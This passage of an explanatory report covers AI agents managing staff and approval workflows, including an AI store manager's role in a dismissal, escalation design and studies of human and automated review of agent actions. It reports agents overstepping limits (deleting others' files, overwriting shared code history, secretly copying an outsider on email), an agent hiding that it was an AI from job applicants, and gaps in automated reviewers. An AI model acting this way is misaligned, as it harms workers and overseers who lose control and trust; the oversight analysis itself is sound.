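Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked. With explanations, the typical participant spent 24% of their viewing time on the advice, up from 19%, and 64% on the rota, down from 71%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people took the explanation as reassurance and checked less, but the rota's share would also fall just because a longer text takes longer to read. The total time spent on the rota did not reliably change. The experiment also didn't measure whether participants accepted the right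 suggestions, so it can't show whether the explanations did any harm. A modest lesson for the shop's agent is that the manager can check a reason like "14 of our last 20", while "Recommended to reduce understaffing" adds little to a request about an understaffed shift.

### The dismissal at Andon Market

In the summer of 2026, an AI agent took part in dismissing an employee at a shop in San Francisco. A dismissal is more serious than a poor decision about one Saturday shift, which costs a few hundred dollars and whose effects end that evening.

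Andon Labs, a startup that tests how well AI agents run real businesses, had put an agent called Luna in charge of the shop, Andon Market. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) recounts that in April the company gave Luna a credit card, internet access and a $100,000 budget, and told it to open a store and hire staff. Luna later dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company announced the dismissal on August 14 and said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026) appeared in TIME the same day.

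Luna had written an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory, and the agent let the lateness pass for weeks, although the headlines suggest that it noticed a problem and acted on it. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

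Andon Labs eventually stepped in and told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", as quoted by The Star. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning. An Andon staff member then told Luna that people at the company had already held formal talks with the employee in person, without success, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME's article. After further prompting, Luna chose dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

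Reports differ on which model was running the store. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is more likely to have been running it at the time of the dismissal, because The Star's article draws on the company's post and The Decoder's report agrees with it. Andon Labs may have opened the store with the older model and upgraded later, which would explain the discrepancy.

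The company also replayed the situation with other models. By its account, the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision as Luna, and weaker ones would have been more hesitant. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, worries that developers are training models to be more ruthless in pursuit of goals. The replays give that worry only slight support. They cover a single situation in which the employee had been late for most shifts, and Petersson himself thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner. Andon's staff had also been the first to raise the question of dismissal. If the replays included that prompting, they tested how models respond to a hint from their employer, not whether a model would start the process by itself, which Luna did not do.

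The evidence doesn't support the further claim that an AI manager approved an unlawful work schedule. Luna approved changes to employees' schedules, and *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's voice, lists staff schedules among the decisions that mostly happen without human input. But nothing in that post suggests that the changes broke any rule. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon's other venture with an AI manager, a café, passed a labour inspection. One inspection can't show that every schedule was lawful, so the risk is still a reason to have ordinary software check hours and rest breaks before any schedule goes out.

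### Who decided

The steps at Andon Market alternated between the agent and the people who ran the experiment.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the rule on lateness | Luna |
| Raised the rule and the employee's future | Andon's staff |
| Recommended a formal warning | Luna |
| Reported that earlier talks had failed | Andon's staff |
| Recommended dismissal, after more prompting | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out | Andon's staff |

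Andon Labs employs everyone at the store, so it always had the formal authority to dismiss staff, but Luna arguably had the real authority. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* notes that the company says it steps in only when the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision, and Petersson did not think this was one. Under that rule, the employee would have stayed if Luna had stuck with a warning.

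But the company didn't follow that rule. A formal warning was neither illegal nor unethical, and the handbook prescribed it as the first step. Andon's staff responded by giving Luna a reason to go further and asking again. Telling an agent about earlier talks is legitimate, since any manager would want to know, but asking whether someone is "really the right fit" is closer to suggesting the answer. In the earlier test among simulated coworkers, agents sometimes gave in even to people without authority, and Andon's staff had a lot of it.

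It is fairest to say that Andon Labs dismissed the employee on a recommendation its own staff had steered. This also weakens the human review, because an approver normally checks someone else's proposal, and here the company reviewed a conclusion it had helped produce. In a more independent process, the company would have given Luna the attendance records, the handbook and a written note of the earlier talks, then asked an open question, such as what should happen next, if anything. Someone who had taken no part in that exchange would have reviewed the answer.

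The episode also shows a weakness in how Luna decided when to ask for help. According to *On Running a Real Business*, Luna turned to "the Board" when it met broken tools, missing capabilities or strategic uncertainties. These triggers don't catch a forgotten rule, because an agent that has lost the handbook doesn't know that anything is missing. A simple counter that alerted a person after the third late arrival in 30 days would have raised the matter weeks earlier, when a warning might have been enough.

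The Next Web reasonably doubts that an ordinary employer would offer the same protection. Andon Labs exists to study how agents fail, so its staff read the conversations closely. A chain with 200 shops and an agent in each would have little reason to do so. A manager there might see only "17 late arrivals in 23 shifts, dismissal recommended", and those figures alone would look conclusive.

### What affected workers need

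A worker in that position needs the decision-maker to have the whole record. At Andon Market the record was mixed. The Next Web reports that Luna issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training. According to 凤凰网, other employees recalled a lenient manager that had told staff not to worry too much about being late. Both accounts may be true. A person told that lateness isn't a problem can reasonably expect a clear warning before being dismissed for it. A request to dismiss someone should therefore include what the agent told them about the rule, their own explanation, and milder options such as a written warning or a later starting time.

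Workers also need to know when they are dealing with an AI. Luna hired staff after phone interviews, some as short as five minutes, and didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless applicants asked. It explained that mentioning this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants", according to The Next Web. But if the fact would deter applicants, they have an interest in knowing it. One worker told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under a manager he called "a damn near non-entity", while workers quoted by Ynetnews called the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

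An absent manager is a problem for anyone who needs an answer. The day after the store opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask for someone to come in. A worker who gets such a message should be able to reach a person who knows whether they have to come in.

In the shop's Saturday case, the most important part of the recommended option is that the shift is voluntary. The message to staff could be as short as "Can you work Saturday, 10:00 to 18:00, for $300? Please answer by 20:30. Saying no won't affect your future shifts." The shop then has to keep that promise. To estimate the cost, its agent needs the overall acceptance rate but not a list of who tends to refuse.

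StaffPro, a language-model agent designed to assign work, gives workers a larger part in the decision. It proposes a schedule, takes their feedback and revises the schedule until they accept. This catches problems that a manager may not know about, such as a parent being unable to work before school opens. The process suits a monthly rota better than a Friday evening, when there may be time for only one round. Workers may also accept a schedule reluctantly. If four people refuse a Saturday, all the pressure falls on the fifth, who may agree only because the agent keeps asking. StaffPro uses feedback to build a profile of each worker, so it could draw a lasting conclusion about someone who turns down a shift because of a sick child. Workers should be able to see and correct their profiles.

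A rota can be unfair even if everyone on it has consented. If the shop gives the overtime to whoever answers first, the people who check their phones most will tend to get it. The agent could instead collect replies for an hour and choose the volunteer who has had the least overtime lately, though everyone would then wait longer for an answer. Hospital staff in the study by Rollwagen and colleagues raised the same concern. They wanted the software to take account of colleagues' wishes, and one said a person should look again at the plan because there are so many of them. Rollwagen and colleagues add that treating every wish equally doesn't necessarily make a rota fair, because fairness may also depend on how evenly it spreads workload, accumulated overtime and granted wishes.

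They also warn that explanations can make a rota seem fairer than it is, citing research by Deck and colleagues in which explanations could make even an unfair system seem fairer. A nurse who reads that the software moved her shift "to reduce understaffing" may accept it without learning that it has moved hers five times and her colleague's once. Showing her those two numbers would let her judge whether the rota is fair.

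Some harms come from what an employer does with the results later. One participant feared that a personnel department could use an efficient schedule as proof that a ward needs fewer nurses. The same could happen in the shop. If the agent covers every gap at the last minute, it will look as though the shop can easily manage with five people off on a Saturday, though the staff may know that they filled those gaps by giving up their weekends. The staff need a say in how the employer uses the system, as well as in each shift.

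Finally, someone who loses a shift or a job needs a way to appeal to a person who can change the decision. Colorado and the European Union have their own rules on this. The reviewer shouldn't be the person who approved the decision, and should hear from the worker directly instead of asking the agent to summarise the complaint. Appeals over lost shifts have to be quick, because a worker can't get a shift back once it has passed.

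## Who receives the request, and what happens while the agent waits

The shop's agent could write to the manager, and then to her deputy at 19:30, because the shop had chosen both people beforehand. An agent without approvers chosen in advance has to find its own, and may settle on whoever is online, or even on the person who wanted the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to mislead agents. One agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person requesting the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

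### The owner, the deputy and the next level up

Every kind of decision an agent may have to escalate needs a named owner, a deputy for when the owner is away, and someone more senior for when neither answers or the decision exceeds their authority. For the broken printer, these might be the office manager, her assistant and the finance director. The assistant must also be given authority to approve spending, perhaps only up to $2,000 and only during the office manager's leave, because being named in an out-of-office message doesn't confer that authority. The agent should contact each of them at an address the company keeps on file, and never just reply in the conversation where the request began.

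*Escalations*, a guide from the automation software company UiPath, lists six ways to choose the recipient. A developer can name one user, enter an email address or group name, offer the task to a whole group, give it to the member with the fewest tasks, rotate tasks among members, or let the agent choose. Rotation suits decisions that anyone in the group may make, such as confirming a delivery address, but the next person in line may not control the equipment budget. Letting the agent choose is riskier still. UiPath checks the agent's choice against the company directory, but being listed there doesn't entitle someone to approve a $740 printer. If the agent finds no valid recipient, the task stays unassigned, so someone has to watch for unassigned tasks.

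The company can decide when to pass a request to the next person by counting back from the deadline. Suppose the seller holds the printer's price until 17:00, placing the order takes 10 minutes, and the deputy and the finance director should each have half an hour to answer. The office manager then has until 15:50 before the request goes to the deputy. If the three of them answer in time on 80%, 70% and 60% of occasions, the chance that nobody does is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4%. The real figure is probably higher, because managers tend to be away at the same time for conferences and holidays.

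An agent should pass a request to someone more senior only when nobody answers or the recipient lacks authority. If the office manager refuses, the agent must not try the finance director next, because it could then keep asking until someone agreed. A person who disagrees with the refusal can still take the request to the director, with the refusal attached.

### Conflicts of interest and two-person decisions

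The owner of a decision shouldn't make it when they have a conflict of interest. For example, the office manager's sister may run the firm that sells the printer, or the agent may be asking whether to pay the office manager's own expenses. The request should then go straight to the finance director, not to an assistant who reports to the office manager. Software can catch the most obvious conflicts by comparing the approver with the requester and the payee, but it can't detect the sister's involvement unless the office manager has declared it. The office manager can still supply facts, such as how the old printer failed, but she shouldn't choose who decides in her place.

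Other actions need two people even when neither has a conflict. Banks call this maker-checker control, in which one person prepares a transfer and another releases it. A sample policy from Microsoft for deletions and changes to live systems requires two approvals within 30 minutes. Needing two answers makes a timeout more likely. If only two people may answer and each independently has an 80% chance of answering in time, both will do so 64% of the time. If the company names three such people and accepts answers from any two, it will get enough answers in time about 90% of the time. The second person should see the full details but not be told that a colleague has already agreed, because knowing this encourages quick approval.

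### When another agent answers

The approver doesn't have to be human. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a pause in which "a person or policy" can decide. A second agent can sensibly answer the request if the principal has authorized it to and it can check something the first agent can't. For example, a purchasing agent with a $500 limit might ask a finance agent that can read the accounts and may release up to $1,000 from the equipment budget.

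Two agents that may each spend $500 can't authorise a $740 purchase by agreeing with each other. A second agent adds little if it relies on the first one's account. In one scripted case from Kodathala and colleagues, an agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email when they saw the agent's description, but all 15 refused when they saw the recipients taken from the email. The second agent therefore needs to see the action itself, and the company needs to tell it which cases to pass to a person who can resolve them.

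Some requests pass through several agents before reaching a person. Version 1.0.0 of the Agent2Agent protocol lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation, and the request passes up the chain of delegation until it reaches someone who can decide. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source project on agent infrastructure, the protocol by design doesn't specify what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The company has to settle all three. Each agent along the way should also forward the original details unchanged, or the office manager may approve a request that has been summarised more than once.

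### The "Escalate" operation

The Escalate operation in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* suspends the agent and hands the decision to someone with more authority. In symbols:

Escalate(σ, κ, α) → σ<sub>pending</sub>

Here σ is the agent's current state (the half-finished purchase), κ is the context (the request with its options and evidence), and α is the authority that should decide (the office manager). The result, σ<sub>pending</sub>, is the purchase on hold. Besides a plain yes, the office manager has six possible responses:

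- *Pause*: wait until a condition resolves, such as Friday's budget meeting.
- *Escalate*: send the decision on to the finance director.
- *Narrow*: continue with less authority, for instance with access to one seller only.
- *Modify*: change the action, perhaps to the $480 printer.
- *Defer*: go ahead only if the repair shop confirms by Thursday that it can't fix the old one.
- *Rollback*: return to an earlier point and undo what the agent has done since, such as placing a hold on the printer.

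The architecture has no separate "deny", so it can represent a refusal only as a pause that never ends. A refusal should close the request so that nobody later mistakes it for one that still needs an answer. A bigger gap is that Escalate has no time limit, although Pause can take a timeout and Defer requires a deadline. An agent that followed the definition literally could wait forever for a manager who had left the company. Anyone who builds the architecture needs to give Escalate a deadline and a default action if nobody answers by then.

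### From proposal to execution

A request can then move through seven states.

| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has written the request but not sent it | Waiting |
| Waiting | An approver has the request and the action can't run | Approved, amended, refused or expired |
| Approved | An entitled person has agreed to one exact action | Executed or expired |
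| Amended | The approver has changed the action | Approved, or a new proposal |
| Refused | The approver has said no | Nothing, unless someone reopens it openly |
| Expired | Time ran out, or circumstances changed | The default on silence, or a new proposal |
| Executed | The action has run | Nothing, because the approval is spent |

In outline, the software does this:

```
state = PROPOSED
save(task, request)
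for person in [owner, deputy, senior], skipping anyone with a conflict:
    state = WAITING
    answer = ask(person, request, until = person.deadline)
    if answer: stop asking

if no answer:      state = EXPIRED; apply(default_on_silence)
else:
    save(answer)                  # if this fails, go no further
    if answer is no:      state = REFUSED
    if answer is yes:     state = APPROVED
    if answer is change:
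        state = AMENDED
        if change is within the rules and person's authority:
            state = APPROVED
        else: write a new request

if state is APPROVED:
    if approval is out of date or conditions have changed:
        state = EXPIRED; write a new request
    else if claim(approval):      # can succeed only once
        run(approved action)
        state = EXECUTED
```

Amendments need care because the approver is proposing an action that nobody has checked. Anthropic's software kit for building agents lets an approver change the details of an action before it runs, or block the action and suggest an alternative. If the office manager replaces the printer with one that costs $5,400, she has exceeded her own $5,000 limit, and the software should catch this just as it would if the agent exceeded its limit.

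The same word can also mean different things in different systems. In Google Cloud's list of task states, "rejected" means the agent decided not to do the task. A company that logs it as the approver's refusal would record the wrong decision-maker.

### Saving the task and resuming it

An approver may take a week to answer, so the software has to save the task somewhere that outlasts the running program. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, stores the task under an identifier and waits indefinitely. Whoever resumes the task has to give the same identifier, because a new one starts an empty task. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide shows how to turn a paused run into text that a database can store, so the server can shut down in the meantime. Anthropic's kit can keep the program waiting, or return "defer" so that the program exits and picks up the saved session later. AG-UI, a protocol that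 connects agents to user interfaces, ends the run and starts a new one that carries the answers (*Interrupts*).

Resuming a task can repeat work. LangGraph, for example, restarts the interrupted step from its beginning. Suppose one step emails the seller to reserve a printer and then asks the office manager for approval. When the manager answers, the step starts over and emails the seller a second reservation. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause, or to make them *idempotent*, so that repeating them has no further effect. The software may also be updated while a saved task waits. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the task and keeping the old version of the kit installed beside the new one.

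The software must also match each answer to the right question. In the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, every question within a task has its own key, and servers should ignore answers to questions they have already settled or replaced. A late approval of Monday's quote therefore can't count as approval of Tuesday's. When a LangGraph step contains several questions, the software matches answers to them by order, so making one question optional risks pairing an answer with the wrong question.

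A signal to resume may not be an approval. If the company approves purchases in a separate system, LangChain recommends treating the signal only as a sign that someone has come back. The agent should then look up the decision in that system and keep waiting if there isn't one.

### What the agent may do in the meantime

While the printer request is pending, the agent can do unrelated work, such as restocking the kitchen. It can also prepare for approval, as long as a refusal would leave nothing to undo or pay for. It might compare delivery dates, draft the order, or place a free hold that expires automatically. It shouldn't cancel the service contract on the old printer, tell staff that a new one is coming, or pay a deposit.

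A deposit shows how such steps take the decision away from the approver. Before the agent pays a deposit, the new printer costs $590 more than the $150 repair. After it pays a non-refundable $100, finishing the purchase costs only $490 more. The office manager can still refuse, but the company would then lose the $100. A useful test is whether refusing at the deadline would cost the company the same as refusing when the agent first asked.

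OpenAI's kit lets approved actions go ahead while others in the same run still wait, which can cause problems when actions that look unrelated depend on each other. For example, if the agent asks separately to scrap the old printer and to buy a new one, and the office manager approves only the scrapping before she leaves for the day, the office is left without a printer. Actions that depend on each other belong in one request that states their order.

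A cancel command doesn't make preparation reversible either. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for tasks, cancelling is only a request, and the server doesn't have to stop the work.

### Defaults on silence

If nobody answers by the deadline, the agent can treat the silence as a refusal, go ahead without approval, keep the request open, or pass it to someone more senior. Each option is right for some requests and harmful for others.

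| Default | Where it is right | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Buying a $740 printer, since the agent can ask again tomorrow | Renewing the company's web address, which lapses at midnight |
| Proceed | Returning faulty toner before the free return period ends | Deleting old customer files that a lawyer on leave needs for a court case |
| Hold | Choosing new chairs, with no date to meet | Paying a refund, while the customer waits three weeks |
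| Pass upward | Releasing the payroll when the usual approver is ill | Paying a disputed invoice, when only the usual approver knows about the dispute |

The office manager may have left the invoice unanswered on purpose. If the request then moves up to the finance director, who knows less about the invoice, the director may pay it. An approver who wants to withhold an answer needs a way to say so, such as a "not yet" button that stops the request from moving up.

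A company can compare refusing with proceeding by estimating three numbers. Let *r* be the chance that the approver would have refused, *L* the loss if the agent does something she would have refused, and *D* the loss if it fails to do something she would have approved. Proceeding on silence costs less when

*r* × *L* < (1 − *r*) × *D*

For the toner, suppose *r* is 5%, a mistaken return costs $10, and missing the return period costs $90. The expected cost is then $0.50 for proceeding and $85.50 for refusing. For the customer files, suppose *r* is only 2%, a wrongful deletion costs $50,000, and keeping the files costs $20. The expected cost is then $1,000 for proceeding and $19.60 for refusing.

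If a company doesn't decide what happens when a request goes unanswered, the software's default may apply. *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide from the data-platform company Snowflake, describes a permission request that fails if the developer has provided no way to answer it, which amounts to a refusal. LangGraph keeps the agent waiting. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* treats a missing timeout as a mistake, because agents can stall indefinitely, and recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. Passing the request upward can't be the only rule, since eventually there is nobody left to ask.

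### Stale approvals

An answer can arrive in time and still be wrong when the agent uses it. An approval should therefore name one exact action, expire, work only once, and be checked against current conditions just before the action runs.

Kodathala and colleagues explain that under European payment rules, the code that authorises a remote payment covers one amount and one payee, and changing either invalidates it. But they found that an action could still change between approval and execution in four of the eight agent systems where they could measure this.

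Suppose that at 10:00 the office manager approves one printer of a named model from a named seller, for up to $760 including delivery, payable to the account ending 2231. The approval expires at 17:00. At 15:00 the agent is ready to order and checks again.

If the price is now $752, the order can go ahead because she allowed for a small rise. If it is $910, her approval no longer covers the order. The agent can't make up the missing $150 from its own $500 allowance, because related orders count as one under its mandate. It has to send a new request that shows both prices, and the office manager may now prefer the repair.

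Or the price may still be $740, but the seller has emailed new bank details for an account ending 9904. A check on the amount alone would let the payment through. Fraudsters send emails like this, so the agent should stop, show the office manager both account numbers, and suggest she phone the seller on a number the company already has.

The order can also match in every detail but no longer make sense, such as when a colleague fixed the old printer at noon. The approval should therefore include the facts it depends on. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that approves marking an invoice as paid, after which the company blocks the supplier. The invoice hasn't changed, but the paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to a particular version of the task's circumstances, so the block invalidates the approval. Slides from a UT Austin course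 set a similar exercise, in which software is about to publish grades for 120 students and one score changes after approval. If the approval includes a *hash* of the score file, a short fingerprint that changes if any score changes, the software can detect the change without comparing every grade.

The agent has to check the price just before it places the order, because the price can change within an hour. If the seller's system allows it, the agent can send the maximum price with the order so that the system makes the final check.

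Single-use approvals also prevent an agent from repeating an action by mistake. Suppose the agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank replies. If the approval still works, the agent may pay twice. EffectMatch marks an approval as used before the action starts and leaves it used even if the program crashes. The agent then has to find out from the bank what happened before it does anything else. The drawback is that the office manager sometimes has to approve the same payment again because the first attempt was never sent.

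Many systems offer standing approvals to reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that permission for a whole session replaces many decisions with one made at the start. In OpenAI's kit, an "always approve" answer lasts for the rest of the run and survives saving and resuming, so permission given on Monday still applies if the run pauses and resumes on Thursday. UiPath can store past answers and reuse them for comparable cases, which could turn one exception into a rule. Kodathala and colleagues propose stricter standing approvals that cover only actions matching every approved detail, except for details the approver has expressly left open within limits. Each approval also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry date.

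The rule that makes an agent ask for approval should be broader than the approval it receives. If a company requires approval only for emails to outsiders, an agent could send the same information without approval by inviting an outsider to a meeting. The five-plane architecture avoids this by requiring approval for anything that sends information outside, whatever tool the agent uses. If a person then approves a meeting invitation, the approval should cover only that invitation.

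### What the record must keep

AWS recommends logging who reviewed each request, why they decided as they did, and when. Someone investigating the printer purchase a year later would need more than that:

- the request exactly as the office manager saw it, with its options and evidence
- everyone who received it, when, and whether they answered
- the answer and the exact action it covered, or the default that applied
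- the result of the last check before the order
- what actually happened, from a source other than the agent

The five-plane architecture adds the chain of delegation behind the agent and the policy rules that applied. It also seals each record and links it to the others so that an auditor can detect a change or deletion. Its records must let the auditor tell a missing record from a case where nothing happened.

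Software should save the approval before running the action, and stop if the save fails. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from an open-source system for managing websites, describes a defect in which the program failed to save an approval, logged a warning and carried on. A destructive action could therefore run with no record of who had approved it.

The agent's report isn't enough to show what happened, because a successful action can have side effects that the agent never sees. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, marking the invoice as paid also makes the database create a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch compares the actual changes with the approved ones before making the changes permanent. In tests on 12 business tasks, it let every correct run through and stopped all 39 combinations of task and fault that the researchers tried. It can't hold back a payment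 that another company's system has already accepted, so when the result is unclear, it records the uncertainty and stops any work that depends on the result.

A company may also have to prove an approval to someone who doesn't trust its logs, such as a supplier in a dispute. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and found that none produced an approval record an outsider could verify. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual IETF proposal and not an adopted standard, would have approvers sign each exact action with a key only they hold. The signature would show that someone used the office manager's key to approve the $740 order, but not that her screen had displayed the right price, so the company would still need to keep a copy of what she saw.

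## How well people review requests, and how many they can handle

A company can record exactly what an office manager saw when she clicked "approve" without knowing whether she read it. She may also review requests less carefully as they accumulate, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both named it as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

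### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review commands before its coding agent, Claude Code, runs them. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

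The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the commands to its *automated reviewer*, a model that checks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer blocked the same share however long the session lasted.

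The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that it let through. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, six more than the automated reviewer alone. A person who reviews as these testers did therefore adds almost nothing as a second check.

With so many testers, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the result applies to other people. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they had less reason to read each command than a developer with a database at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes could be harder to spot.

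The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue may not explain all of it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so Anthropic compared different testers rather than the same testers early and late. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

### What users do with real prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if only 1% of prompts should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

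Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They can accept a plan, accept it but check each edit, or send it back with changes, so many rejections are probably corrections to the work rather than responses to danger. Still, people clearly engage with proposals about what they want done. The question "Which printer should we buy?" is more like a plan than a shell command, so an office manager may review it better than the testers reviewed commands. Anthropic planted no harmful plans, so its data can't show how many harmful plans users would catch.

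Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow any Python or similar program, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

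Repeated approval is also weak evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that it may reflect fatigue instead of preference. Software that offers a standing permission after the tenth identical "yes" could therefore make a tired user's habit permanent. Some users seem to choose a different kind of oversight deliberately. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often.

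Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

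Nobody assigned these sessions to a mode at random. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged one in 1,000 automated sessions but only one in 3,000 manual ones, serious harm would have occurred in 2.4 of every 100,000 automated sessions and 2.1 of every 100,000 manual ones, which reverses the ranking. The test with planted commands is better evidence because people and the automated reviewer judged the same commands.

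### How automated reviewers work and when they call a person

Claude Code's automated reviewer checks only some actions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without review. Other actions, such as running shell commands, go to a classifier that makes a quick first pass and errs towards blocking. A slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

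OpenAI's Codex has a similar arrangement. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides, in place of the user, whether to approve an action that would leave the *sandbox*, the closed-off area where Codex normally works. According to OpenAI's documentation, this reviewer also sees the results of earlier actions and can look up missing facts, though it rarely looks anything up.

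When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user about actions one at a time, or stops if no user is present. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, users can also write rules that send certain actions to a person regardless of the classifier's decision. If Anthropic's server is reviewing an action and returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

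All of these routes to a person begin with a block, a written rule or a technical failure, so an action that the classifier wrongly allows never reaches anyone. Every block also counts the same, whatever the stakes, so three blocked attempts at something trivial will bring in the user, while one blocked attempt to delete a database may not. A company that wants a person to decide on database deletions should write a rule requiring it.

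The classifier makes mistakes, so Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes and calls the classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user, for example, had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions themselves, so attentive people can catch mistakes of this kind.

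This advice is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% unless the emphasis is on "careful". Someone who reviews three major changes a week, knows the system and has time to ask questions is in a much better position than a tester at the sixtieth prompt. But if the same person also has to click through a hundred routine requests a day, the major changes may get no more attention than the rest.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

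Automated reviewers do much worse when an action crosses a limit that the user never stated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the reviewers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only their own. The reviewers approved between 54% (Claude Code) and 93% (Codex) of the actions that went outside the intended limits.

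Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human approver with the same information would also have had no basis for refusing them. Using a stronger model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model declined to give verdicts, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

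Adding one sentence about the limits helped all three. The sentence might say that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to one named component. When Yang and colleagues gave the reviewers the same actions again with the limits stated, the share of out-of-scope actions they approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Because the sentences came from the answer key, a real mandate would probably help less. Even so, a company with a vague mandate is likely to gain more from rewriting it than from buying a better reviewer.

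### Experiments in which people reviewed better

People caught far more in two experiments that gave them fewer requests and described the actions in ordinary language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that overreached while completing 94% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

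They treated the seven differently, approving 88% of the unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% of the public posts announcing that the user was travelling. People seem to have judged actions by whether they would mind them, not by whether they had authorised them. That is sensible for one's own errands, but it could lead an approver to misapply a company's spending limit.

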